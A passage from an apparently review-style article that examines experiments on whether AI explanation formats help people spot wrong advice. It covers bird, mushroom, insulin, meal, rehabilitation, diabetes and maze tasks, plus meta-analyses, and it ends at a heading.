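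These results cannot show whether any explanation is better than advice alone. Participants did not see the species name, so without an explanation they would have had nothing to judge. Kim and colleagues therefore compared their performance with guessing. In real use, a person would see the name and could combine it with what they know about birds.

Another problem was that people did not see the resemblances that the prototype networks found. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's was only 0.06 for ProtoTree and not significantly different from zero for ProtoPNet. A prototype can't help someone check a prediction if she doesn't see why the network matched it to the image.

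However, the experiment may have been unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that Kim and colleagues hid the strength of each match and divided the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these networks work. Fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity can also differ greatly between people. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. The published ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and participants judged only the last two. A version faithful to the network might have been harder to use.

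Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Someone who acted on this preference would give up accuracy for explanations that barely helped people recognise errors.

### Mushroom picking

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) studied picking wild mushrooms with help from an AI, a task where mistakes could be dangerous. They compared Grad-CAM, nearest neighbours and concepts with 501 participants, each working under one condition. The concepts came from network dissection, which looks for recognisable patterns, such as a texture or colour, that parts of a network respond to.

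Nearest-neighbour examples generally improved people's decisions the most. Casolin and colleagues report that examples helped people identify wrong advice but did not help when the advice was right. This is better than a general increase in acceptance, which would have made people worse at identifying wrong advice. Heatmaps had no significant effect in either case.

The effects also differed from mushroom to mushroom. Humer and colleagues found that explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' lorikeets and malamutes, where the same format exposed one mistake and made another more convincing. The average effect of a format therefore depends heavily on which pictures the experimenters choose.

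In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, the same team (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues) gave one group both heatmaps and examples. This group made better decisions and had more appropriate levels of trust than people without explanations. Because the group saw both formats, the experiment cannot separate their effects, but the later results suggest that the examples were responsible.

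Adding a second explanation format does not always help. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, people shown neighbours with SHAP highlighting did not differ significantly from people shown neighbours alone. But *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays, found that written explanations caused significant over-reliance and that adding heatmaps reduced it. A heatmap may be more useful alongside text because readers can check whether the text describes the highlighted area.

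### Explanations that do not fit the advice

An explanation can be faulty even when the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested the effect of such faults in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Their 136 participants identified birds before and after seeing advice, half of which was right. Some saw a written description with the advice, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly", and others saw the three most similar training images without labels.

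Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the *predicted* species. A correct set of examples contained three birds of that species, while an incorrect set contained at least two birds of other species. Each participant saw three birds in each of these four combinations:

| Advice | Examples fit the advice | Examples do not fit the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Three birds of the true species | Nashville warbler, correctly named, beside a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart |
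| Wrong | Three birds of the wrong species | Tennessee warbler, misnamed as an orange-crowned warbler, beside three Tennessee warblers |

The word "correct" is confusing in the second row. Three images of orange-crowned warblers would be a correct explanation of the wrong advice, and would support the mistake. The three images of Tennessee warblers count as an incorrect explanation, even though they are strong evidence of the bird's actual species.

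Casolin and colleagues summarize the results as showing that examples were particularly deceptive when they disagreed with the advice. They suggest that people decided whether to trust the AI simply by checking whether the examples matched its advice. Experts were also more likely than others to be misled when the examples matched wrong advice. Such a check could explain both findings, because it would lead people to reject correct advice when the examples didn't match and accept wrong advice when they did.

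That habit may still be reasonable in ordinary use, where mismatched examples would probably be more common when the AI is wrong. It was useless in the experiment by design, because half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice came with mismatched examples.

For instance, the bird classifier was right on about 86 percent of the pictures from which Morrison and colleagues made their selection. Suppose that mismatched examples accompany 10 percent of its right predictions and 50 percent of its wrong ones. The chance that a prediction with mismatched examples is wrong would then be

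(0.14 × 0.5) / (0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.1) = 0.45

That is more than three times the usual error rate, so a mismatch would be a good reason to look again, but not to reject the advice automatically. People in Casolin and colleagues' experiment could also learn almost nothing from mismatches, which accompanied one of the seven right recommendations and one of the five wrong ones.

People can use this signal only if they notice it. A painted bunting looks nothing like a Nashville warbler, but many other species are hard to tell apart without labels. A label under each example would make the mismatch obvious.

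### Why neighbours help in some experiments and not others

Whether nearest-neighbour examples help people notice the AI's errors seems to depend mostly on how much the wrong category looks like the true one. The examples helped on ImageNet, where the two often looked clearly different, but made errors more convincing for dog breeds, which looked more alike. The mushroom results fit this pattern if the species the AI wrongly predicted tended to look different from the true species.

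The method of choosing neighbours matters too. Nguyen and colleagues always took them from the predicted class, as Cau and colleagues did with handwritten digits. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per category, so even the wrong category will often contain a few that look similar to the picture. Showing the closest images from any class could reveal the true class, but only if the network ranks images from that class among the closest, which it seldom did in Casolin and colleagues' experiment.

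Labels could explain part of the contrast with the income and biography tasks, where people could see when the model had been wrong about both neighbours. None of the bird experiments showed people this. It's unclear how much labels would help with photographs, because an image network is rarely wrong about the pictures it was trained on. Neighbours from a separate set of pictures would give a more realistic record of its errors.

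Differences in users' knowledge explain less than we might expect. In Cau and colleagues' experiment, neighbours made people less accurate at classifying digits, which everyone can read. Leichtmann and colleagues found that knowledge about mushrooms had no effect on performance. Nguyen and colleagues asked people before each picture whether they knew the predicted category. With neighbours, people were only 2 points more accurate on ImageNet categories they knew than on ones they didn't, and 1 point less accurate on dog breeds they knew. Knowing what a malamute is does not help much unless a person also knows how it differs from an Eskimo dog.

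## Health and nutrition decisions

Users of health-advice systems range from patients choosing an insulin dose at home to doctors with decades of practice. Most of the larger experiments on health tasks have recruited laypeople, and the few comparisons with clinicians are small.

### Insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and the right dose depends on exercise, alcohol, stress and other factors. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked healthy Dutch volunteers to imagine that they had the disease and to choose a higher or lower dose than usual. A fictitious system that followed a few fixed rules gave them advice. One group saw the advice explained with a rule, another saw it explained with examples, and a third saw no explanation.

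Both explanations also covered the advice that the system had not given. A rule might be that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30, so the rule format contained a counterfactual. The example format might describe yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and a lower dose proved correct, and a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and a normal dose proved correct. These outcomes were real, but people couldn't use them to spot the system's mistakes, because both came from days when its advice had been right. In the income task of Chen, Liao and colleagues, neighbours helped most when they showed that the model had been wrong.

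The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice situations, they saw 30 new ones, predicted the system's advice, and picked which of three factors had decided it. People who had seen rules picked the deciding factor significantly more often than the other two groups. People without explanations still picked it nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Neither format significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. People who had seen rules had a stronger sense that they understood the system than people without explanations, but across all participants this feeling did not correlate with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

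The second experiment tested the decisions of 45 new participants. This time the system used three slightly wrong thresholds. For example, temperatures above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the system accounted for heat only above 31 degrees. Its advice was right in two-thirds of the cases. Participants got feedback on 18 practice cases, then made 30 decisions using the advice and any explanation they were given.

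People followed the advice more often with examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than without an explanation. The result for rules is fragile because it depends on excluding one participant, who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, neither format improved performance, but the discussion section describes small improvements with both, the larger one with examples. Both descriptions fit the data, because the differences were not significant (p = 0.192). With about 15 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller but still useful benefit.

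Even a real improvement in accuracy could have come just from people accepting more advice. With this system, if people accepted both right and wrong advice 15 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 5 points. Van der Waa and colleagues report how often people followed the advice overall, not separately for right and wrong advice, so we can't calculate d′. Since people followed the advice clearly more often but were hardly more accurate, some of the extra advice they followed was probably wrong.

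In principle, people could have used the rules to spot the system's errors. Someone who had learned from the feedback that 28 degrees calls for a higher dose could have objected to a rule that put the boundary at 31. But people had only six wrong recommendations from which to learn three correct thresholds.

### Fat content of meals

Predicting a system's advice is a proxy task, which researchers use as a substitute for the decision they care about. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this substitute is reliable. They showed online workers 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75 percent of the plates.

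The example format showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar. The rule format listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised and, in the decision task, also showed whether they made up the stated percentage of fat. This is looser than an if-then condition, but it requires the same kind of reasoning, from general facts about ingredients to a particular plate.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its advice, and 65 saw its advice with examples for half of the plates and rules for the other half.

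| Task | Measure | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding about the meal | Correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

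A designer who tested only how well people predicted the AI's answers would conclude that examples and rules work equally well. In the decision task, however, people resisted wrong advice significantly more often with examples than with rules (p = 0.01), while the small difference on right advice was not significant. People preferred examples when predicting the AI's answers but rules when making decisions, so a designer who relied on the preferences of people using the real system would have chosen the format that led them to follow wrong advice more often.

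Examples seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, not just made them more sceptical. On a question with only two answers, people accepted 78 percent of right advice and 37 percent of wrong advice with examples (d′ = 1.10), compared with 81 and 52 percent with rules (d′ = 0.83). The difference in d′ is about 1.8 standard errors if we treat every decision as independent. Buçinca and colleagues report a much stronger interaction between explanation type and the correctness of the advice (p < 0.0001), but that test seems to include the advice-only group. They also repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

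It is harder to say whether either format was better than no explanation. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with advice alone and 74 percent with explanations. The 6-point gain from adding explanations was significant (p = 0.02), but with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, accepting 12 percentage points more of its advice at random could also produce that gain. The paper does not report the advice-only group's results separately for right and wrong advice. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75 percent accuracy, so there was no complementary performance.

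The AI's errors were also unusually easy to see in an explanation because it had mistaken one food for another. In one case, it took churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the churros with four plates of fries could notice the difference. A list of ingredients could reveal the same mistake, but only to someone who checked it against the picture. Neither format would have given such a clue if the AI had recognised the food but misjudged how much butter was in it. Nguyen and colleagues' bee eater is a similar case, where people could spot an error from the neighbours because the wrong category looked so different.

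Buçinca and colleagues think the ranking changed because the two tasks required different amounts of mental effort. People predicting an AI's answer from an explanation had to study it, and they found rules more demanding than examples. People deciding about a meal could avoid this effort by accepting the advice. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations, and they also differed in pay and in the wording of the explanations.

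A third study, in which 11 people thought aloud while deciding, gives the idea some support. Eight preferred examples, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them think harder. But 11 people are too few to establish this, and most were graduate students rather than online workers.

The problem with proxy tasks also affects the insulin experiments. Rules did best in the first experiment, which tested whether people understood the system, but examples did slightly better than rules in the experiment that tested decisions, although the difference was not significant. Casolin and colleagues likewise found that people who were better at predicting an AI's answers did not rely on it more appropriately.

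### Stroke rehabilitation

Therapists watch how stroke patients move to judge which exercises the patients need. For *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten students with no rehabilitation experience to assess videos of patients trying to raise a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. Participants scored how far the patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning. They answered alone first and again after seeing a neural network's advice.

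In one condition, a chart showed the three most important features according to SHAP, such as the maximum angle of the shoulder, for the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other condition added written counterfactuals, which stated how far certain features would have to change for the network to give a different score. The experiment therefore tested adding counterfactuals to feature attributions rather than replacing one with the other. It had no advice-only condition.

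Each person saw eight cases per condition. The network was right about three and wrong about five. The next table shows how acceptance changed when counterfactuals were added. The percentage points come from dividing the published counts by the number of decisions.

| Participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 6 fewer out of 21 (−29 points) | 11 fewer out of 35 (−31 points) |
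| Laypeople | 4 fewer out of 30 (−13 points) | 28 fewer out of 50 (−56 points) |

According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21 percent. That figure is the net gain in correct decisions (29 of 136), which combines fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong with more mistakes when it was right. Over-reliance itself fell by 39 of 85 cases (46 percentage points), and under-reliance rose by 10 of 51 cases (20 percentage points).

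Therapists rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, by almost the same amount, so they seem to have become less accepting of advice overall rather than better at telling the two apart. The two changes differed by 3 points, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 20 points, so their ability to tell correct from incorrect advice may still have improved or declined considerably.

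Laypeople's results look more like discrimination, since acceptance fell by 43 points more for wrong advice than for right advice. However, the F1 scores in Lee and Chew's paper, which balance missed cases against false alarms, cast doubt on this. The network's advice lowered laypeople's F1 scores from those of their first answers, by 18.0 points with feature scores alone and by 14.0 points when counterfactuals were added. These drops differ by only 4 points, whereas the counts imply that laypeople made 30 percent more of their decisions correctly with counterfactuals. The two measures are not directly comparable, but such a large mismatch suggests that laypeople's first answers were already better in the counterfactual condition, perhaps because its videos were easier for them.

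The mix of cases also favoured any format that made people sceptical. The network was right about only 37.5 percent of the cases in the experiment, far less than usual, because the researchers had chosen extra errors. Suppose that it was right 85 percent of the time instead, and that acceptance changed by the same amounts as in the table. Therapists' accuracy would then fall by about 20 points with counterfactuals:

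−0.85 × 29 + 0.15 × 31 = −20

Laypeople's would fall by about 3 points, because even their large gain on wrong advice would apply to few cases.

The same problem affects the trust ratings. Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with feature scores alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the system's accuracy of 37.5 percent. But that accuracy resulted from how they chose the cases, and a rating of 45 would probably be too low for the network's normal performance.

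Counterfactuals also slowed decisions, from an average of 57 seconds to 75. One therapist found the chart quicker to read than the text, while another thought the counterfactuals offered "a second view". The therapists seem to have considered the counterfactuals, unlike the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' interviews, who generally ignored them.

### Gestational diabetes and other clinical decisions

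Researchers in Ireland compared feature scores with a nearest neighbour on a task closer to everyday medicine, predicting whether a pregnant woman would develop gestational diabetes. They analysed the answers of 25 practitioners in 2022, including 19 obstetricians. Each practitioner estimated the risk for four women from 0 to 100 percent, saw whether a support vector machine classed the woman as high or low risk, and then gave a second estimate. The classifier was right about two women and wrong about two. Practitioners saw a SHAP chart for one correct and one wrong prediction, and the most similar past patient for the other two.

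The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

They counted "high risk" as 100 percent and "low risk" as 0. A doctor who raises a risk estimate from 40 to 55 percent after seeing "high risk" therefore gives the advice a weight of 15 / 60 = 0.25.

The weight that practitioners gave to the advice did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.775). More importantly, practitioners did not weigh right and wrong advice significantly differently with either format. With the neighbour, they gave somewhat more weight to wrong advice, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.206). Years of experience made no significant difference either.

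The design made it difficult for the neighbour to help. The neighbour always came from the predicted class, as in the experiments of Cau and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, so its outcome supported the classifier's prediction even when the prediction was wrong. One obstetrician objected that a single similar patient is not informative and asked for a comparison with a large group.

The measure can also record agreement as rejection. A doctor who already puts the risk at 80 percent has little reason to change her estimate when she sees "high risk", but if she leaves it unchanged, she gets a weight of zero, the same as someone who rejected the advice. Each person saw only one right and one wrong recommendation in each format, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. It also had no advice-only condition, so it can't show whether the explanations increased over-reliance.

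Forty percent of the practitioners preferred feature scores, 4 percent preferred the neighbour and 48 percent wanted both. Those who preferred feature scores did not give more weight to advice that came with the scores.

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) studied a wider range of formats with 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems. According to a description from King's College London, the conditions were no explanation, local explanations, examples, counterfactuals and global explanations, and the recommendations included both correct and incorrect ones. All practitioners worked with all the formats and then gave interviews.

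The practitioners found two of the four formats easier to understand than the others. How useful they considered a format for adjusting their trust depended partly on whether it fitted the constraints of their job. Naiseh and colleagues also warn that any kind of explanation can lead to over-reliance. These findings can help designers make a screen that a busy doctor will read, but, as in the meal experiment, people's opinions about a format do not establish that it helps them reject wrong advice.

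In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and concluded that the explanations' effectiveness in real medical settings remains underexplored.

A recent study of laypeople suggests that explanations written by language models may carry particular risks in medicine. Digital Health Insights reports that participants made diagnoses with the AI's answer alone, with similar images, or with a written explanation from a language model. When the AI was right, written explanations improved accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the other two formats did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with written explanations and 14.6 percent with the answer alone. This is mostly what would happen if written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, and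 it matches what Si and colleagues found with factual claims. The chest X-ray results in *Fool Me Once?* show that clinicians are susceptible too.

### What training changes

The clearest comparison of trained and untrained users comes from the rehabilitation task. The network's advice lowered therapists' F1 scores by 8.6 points when they saw only feature scores and by 2.8 points when counterfactuals were added. Laypeople's scores fell much more in both conditions, probably because they were less able to judge the patient's movement. The therapists' smaller losses come from knowing the task and don't show that experts benefit more from the explanations.

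Professional training also does not guarantee useful knowledge of the particular question. In the Irish experiment, practitioners' first estimates of risk for the same woman ranged from 5 to 80 percent in one case and from 10 to 90 percent in another. If experts disagree that much, many of them have no firm answer to check a feature score against. One reason is that doctors do not normally express this risk as a percentage, so the task may have been less familiar than it looked.

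Another possibility is to train people on the AI system before they use it to make decisions. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) proposed that health professionals in stroke rehabilitation learn to use the AI by exploring a patient's nearest neighbours, the training cases most similar to that patient, so that they later rely on it more appropriately. Training gives them time to look for patterns in the AI's behaviour, which is difficult while a patient is waiting. Testing whether this works better than practice cases with feedback would require a comparison group with equal practice and no neighbours.

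Small samples make these questions difficult to settle, though a within-person design helps. Suppose each clinician sees 10 right and 6 wrong recommendations with each of two formats, and any two decisions of the same kind by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. A study would then need about 47 clinicians for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 30 percent, and about 71 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice. With seven therapists and five wrong recommendations per condition, Lee and Chew had that chance only if acceptance of wrong advice fell by nearly 30 points.

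## Choosing a format for a given decision

Nearest-neighbour examples made the AI's errors easier to notice on everyday objects but harder to notice on dog breeds, so a general ranking of formats would be little use to someone designing for one particular decision. Asking four questions about the decision is more useful. If designers start with the question that is easiest to answer, they can rule out some formats without running an experiment.

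### Does the explanation look different when the advice is wrong?

If an explanation looks the same whether the advice is right or wrong, readers can't use it to tell the two apart. A designer can often check for this without any participants by generating explanations for a few hundred past cases that the model did not train on, then comparing the explanations of right and wrong predictions.

Suppose a bank's AI predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and shows the most similar past applicants with their true outcomes. Suppose also that these outcomes contradict 20 percent of the AI's correct predictions and 50 percent of its wrong ones. A contradiction is then a sign of error, but what a loan officer should do about it depends on how accurate the AI is.

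| Out of 100 applicants | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that the neighbours contradict | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong predictions that the neighbours contradict | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that a contradicted prediction is wrong | 10 / 26 = 38% | 20 / 32 = 62.5% |
| Accuracy if the officer accepts everything | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy if she overrides every contradicted prediction | 74% | 68% |

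With the better AI, she corrects 10 errors but overrides 16 correct predictions. Contradictions are 2.5 times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right, and overriding the AI at every contradiction improves accuracy only if this ratio is greater than the AI's odds of being right. Those odds are 4 (80 to 20) for the better AI and 1.5 (60 to 40) for the weaker one, so overriding helps only with the weaker one. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 71 percent.

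An officer who overrides every contradicted prediction accepts 80 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice with either AI, so her d′ is 0.84 with both. A positive d′ shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not that she should act on it automatically. With the better AI, a contradiction is more useful as a reason to look again than as a reason to override. If the officer judged the 26 contradicted cases herself and got 75 percent of them right, overall accuracy would rise to 83.5 percent.

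If she has no view of her own, she should accept contradicted advice from the better AI, although 38 percent of it will be wrong. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld call this strategy-graded reliance, following the AI when it is *expected* to do better than the person. If we judged reliance by outcomes, we would still count 10 of these 26 decisions as over-reliance.

A count of contradictions can miss differences that appear only when someone reads the explanation alongside the case. For example, a line drawn through a maze may look much the same whether the route is right or wrong until someone compares it with the walls. A designer who finds no difference in a summary of the explanations should therefore also check some of them against their cases.

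*Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a more general way to value information before anyone uses it. It imagines an ideal judge who knows how often each outcome goes with each piece of information, and who always takes the best action:

value of information = best expected score with it − best expected score without it

In one example, based on hospital records and chest X-rays, a doctor scores 1 for ordering a biopsy on someone who has a disease, 0 for ordering one on someone who doesn't, and 0.5 for ordering none. An ideal judge scores about 0.12 more with the patient's data than without it, an improvement of roughly 25 percent, and this is the most anyone could gain by telling patients apart. If this gain were close to zero, no explanation could improve decisions much.

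The researchers also calculated what the judge could achieve with only an explanation. Showing the most similar patient with the same predicted label, or the most similar one with a different label, was more useful than showing LIME or SHAP scores. Every format was far less useful than the patient's full data, and the researchers warn that this ranking may not match how well the formats work in practice.

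They also prove that once the ideal judge has the model's inputs, an explanation computed from those inputs and the prediction adds nothing. This judge would learn nothing even from the neighbours' true outcomes, because the judge already knows how outcomes depend on the data. Real doctors don't know this, so an explanation can still help them notice or use information they would otherwise miss. An explanation adds little if it reveals only the AI errors that people already catch on their own, so it helps to check which errors those are.

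Guo and colleagues used a similar benchmark to show that some tasks leave hardly any room for improvement. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, an ideal judge choosing between each participant's answer and the classifier's would have done only marginally better than always following the classifier, so no explanation format could have produced much complementary performance.

Guo and colleagues also group similar cases and check the result on cases they did not use to form the groups, to avoid assuming that the judge knows every outcome in advance.

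### Can the user see the difference?

People in the income and biography tasks of Chen, Liao and colleagues hardly used nearly balanced LIME scores as a warning about the model's prediction. A designer who finds such a signal can state it in words, such as "the model was close to predicting the opposite".

Other signals depend on what the user knows. Fok and Weld describe two ways a user can go wrong even if she studies the explanation. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which reassures her, or a bad reason for a correct answer, which leads her to reject it. Even if she avoids the second mistake, she has to solve the problem herself, so she saves no time.

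They compare this with research on how groups solve problems. Laughlin and Adamopoulos found that a member with the right answer can convince the others under four conditions:

- The group agrees on the terms and rules of the problem.
- The available information is sufficient for a solution.
- The members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer.

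A suggested crossword answer meets the third condition because someone who can't finish the puzzle can still see that the word fits the clue and the squares. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't meet it for most readers.

Before a full experiment, a small trial can test whether an explanation format helps people find wrong predictions. The designer could show a few intended users a dozen explained predictions, tell them half are wrong, and ask them to find the wrong ones. If they can't do it with this warning and plenty of time, they are unlikely to do it during ordinary work. A good result would be less conclusive, because people look harder for errors when they know there are six to find.

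### Is checking cheaper than deciding alone?

People may skip a check they are able to make. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right about 80 percent of the time.

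| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether the AI's route was highlighted | 340 | Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, with no clear effect on the smaller ones |
| Route highlighted, or described in words ("left, up, right…") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | More over-reliance with the words |
| How obvious it was that a route crossed a wall | 286, all but 31 from the first two experiments | No over-reliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
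| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | They gave up more for harder mazes and for highlighted routes |

A person can solve a 10-by-10 maze about as quickly as they can check a route through it. In a 50-by-50 maze, following a highlighted line is much faster than searching for the exit, so the explanation makes checking worthwhile. A written route is harder to follow and did not reduce over-reliance compared with showing no route.

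The size of the bonus matters for a similar reason. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, a check that catches and corrects every error is worth 12.5 cents per maze with the larger bonus but only a quarter of a cent with the smaller one, and few people would trace a long route for that little.

In an exploratory analysis of the largest mazes, highlighting also raised overall accuracy. Since most of the advice was right, this suggests that people did not simply become more sceptical of all of it.

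The experiments have several weaknesses as a guide to other tasks:

- **The errors were visible by design.** Every wrong suggestion came with a route that crossed a wall, and every right one came with a valid route. SHAP scores for a wrong prediction contain no such giveaway.
- **The effect of maze size is uncertain.** The 95 percent intervals for the effect of highlighting on small and medium mazes both include the effect estimated for large mazes. The main tests compared highlighting with no highlighting at each size, and did not test whether the effect grew with size.
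- **Some groups took part at different times.** The researchers recruited the written-route group separately and compared it with the highlighted-route group from the first experiment.
- **Only 15 people saw the routes that turned blue.** Each of them saw about three wrong suggestions, so the absence of over-reliance is based on roughly 45 decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that mazes are low-stakes and somewhat enjoyable, and have a definite answer. A doctor has more reason to check advice than someone solving a maze for a few cents, but she may have no quick way to check it.

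Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical puzzles, which are hard to find but quick to check. Whether an explanation makes an answer easier to verify depends on the question as well as the format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the rest of the review is negative.

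As evidence, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judge that the explanation did not help people verify the AI's advice. In 21 of these, teams of people and AI did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than both people alone and the AI alone. The teams in the other three did achieve it, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanation did enable verification, and all five teams achieved complementary performance.

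This pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were known, and that decision is partly a matter of judgement. For example, one could argue that an extract lets people verify the answer to a quiz question, but an extract also led the experts to reject "Copernicus".

The list also contains little about example-based formats. It places Nguyen and colleagues' image experiment under heatmaps, although nearest-neighbour examples did best on everyday objects. It also places Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment under feature importance, although examples helped people resist wrong advice better than rules did.

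An explanation can improve decisions without verifying anything. In the loan example, contradictory neighbours don't prove that a prediction is wrong, but using them raises the accuracy of decisions with the weaker AI from 60 to 68 percent. Fok and Weld partly allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. They suggest, for instance, that highlighting 90 percent of a route through a maze might still help. But if any evidence about the answer counts as partial verification, their claim becomes hard to disprove.

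Even if the general claim is too strong, a designer can still learn from timing a few users as they decide cases alone and as they check AI advice using its explanation. If checking takes as long as deciding, busy users will probably skip it, and those who do check will save no time.

### Does something cheaper work as well?

Anyone choosing a format should compare an explanation with the advice alone and with simpler additions, such as a confidence score or a statement of the AI's accuracy. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's study, showing a confidence score led people to follow the AI more when it was more certain, but showing SHAP scores did not.

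The best alternative depends on the problem. If people misjudge the AI's overall accuracy, Guo and colleagues suggest that telling them its accuracy on new cases may be enough. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also help. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, they found that this workflow brought people's overall use of the advice closer to the ideal level. It did not help them choose *which* advice to follow, and their discrimination loss was slightly higher. To make that choice better, people need information that differs between cases, such as a confidence score or an explanation.

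Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments to estimate how much an explanation typically adds to advice alone. They usually report a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is 1.2 percentage points.

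| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of adding an explanation to advice | Does it separate formats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) | 9 articles, of which some had an advice-only group | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | No, only types of data |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | About 370 results on AI-assisted decisions | No significant improvement | Not in the finding cited here |
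| Haag (2026) | 27 articles | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Yes |

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, could compare explanations with advice alone in only 11 cases, with 999 observations. They estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular system. The figure for Vaccaro and colleagues comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which also reports that roughly half of the studies provided an explanation.

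*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had far more data, with 7,706 participants in the comparison with advice alone. The average effect was just significant, but it was largest (0.28) in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. In low-risk studies it was only 0.05 and not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

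Haag also calculated the effect of each format:

| Format | Average effect compared with advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution had a significant effect, but this does not show that it is the best format, because the three effects did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals also include benefits larger than the one estimated for feature attribution. The examples category combines designs that should work differently, since neighbours chosen only from the predicted class cannot provide evidence against the prediction.

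Both Haag and the 2022 meta-analysis measured accuracy, so their averages don't show whether explanations help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. They also don't show whether explanations work better than confidence scores, because the 2022 analysis counted some confidence scores as explanations and Haag included some in the advice-only group.

### A pilot

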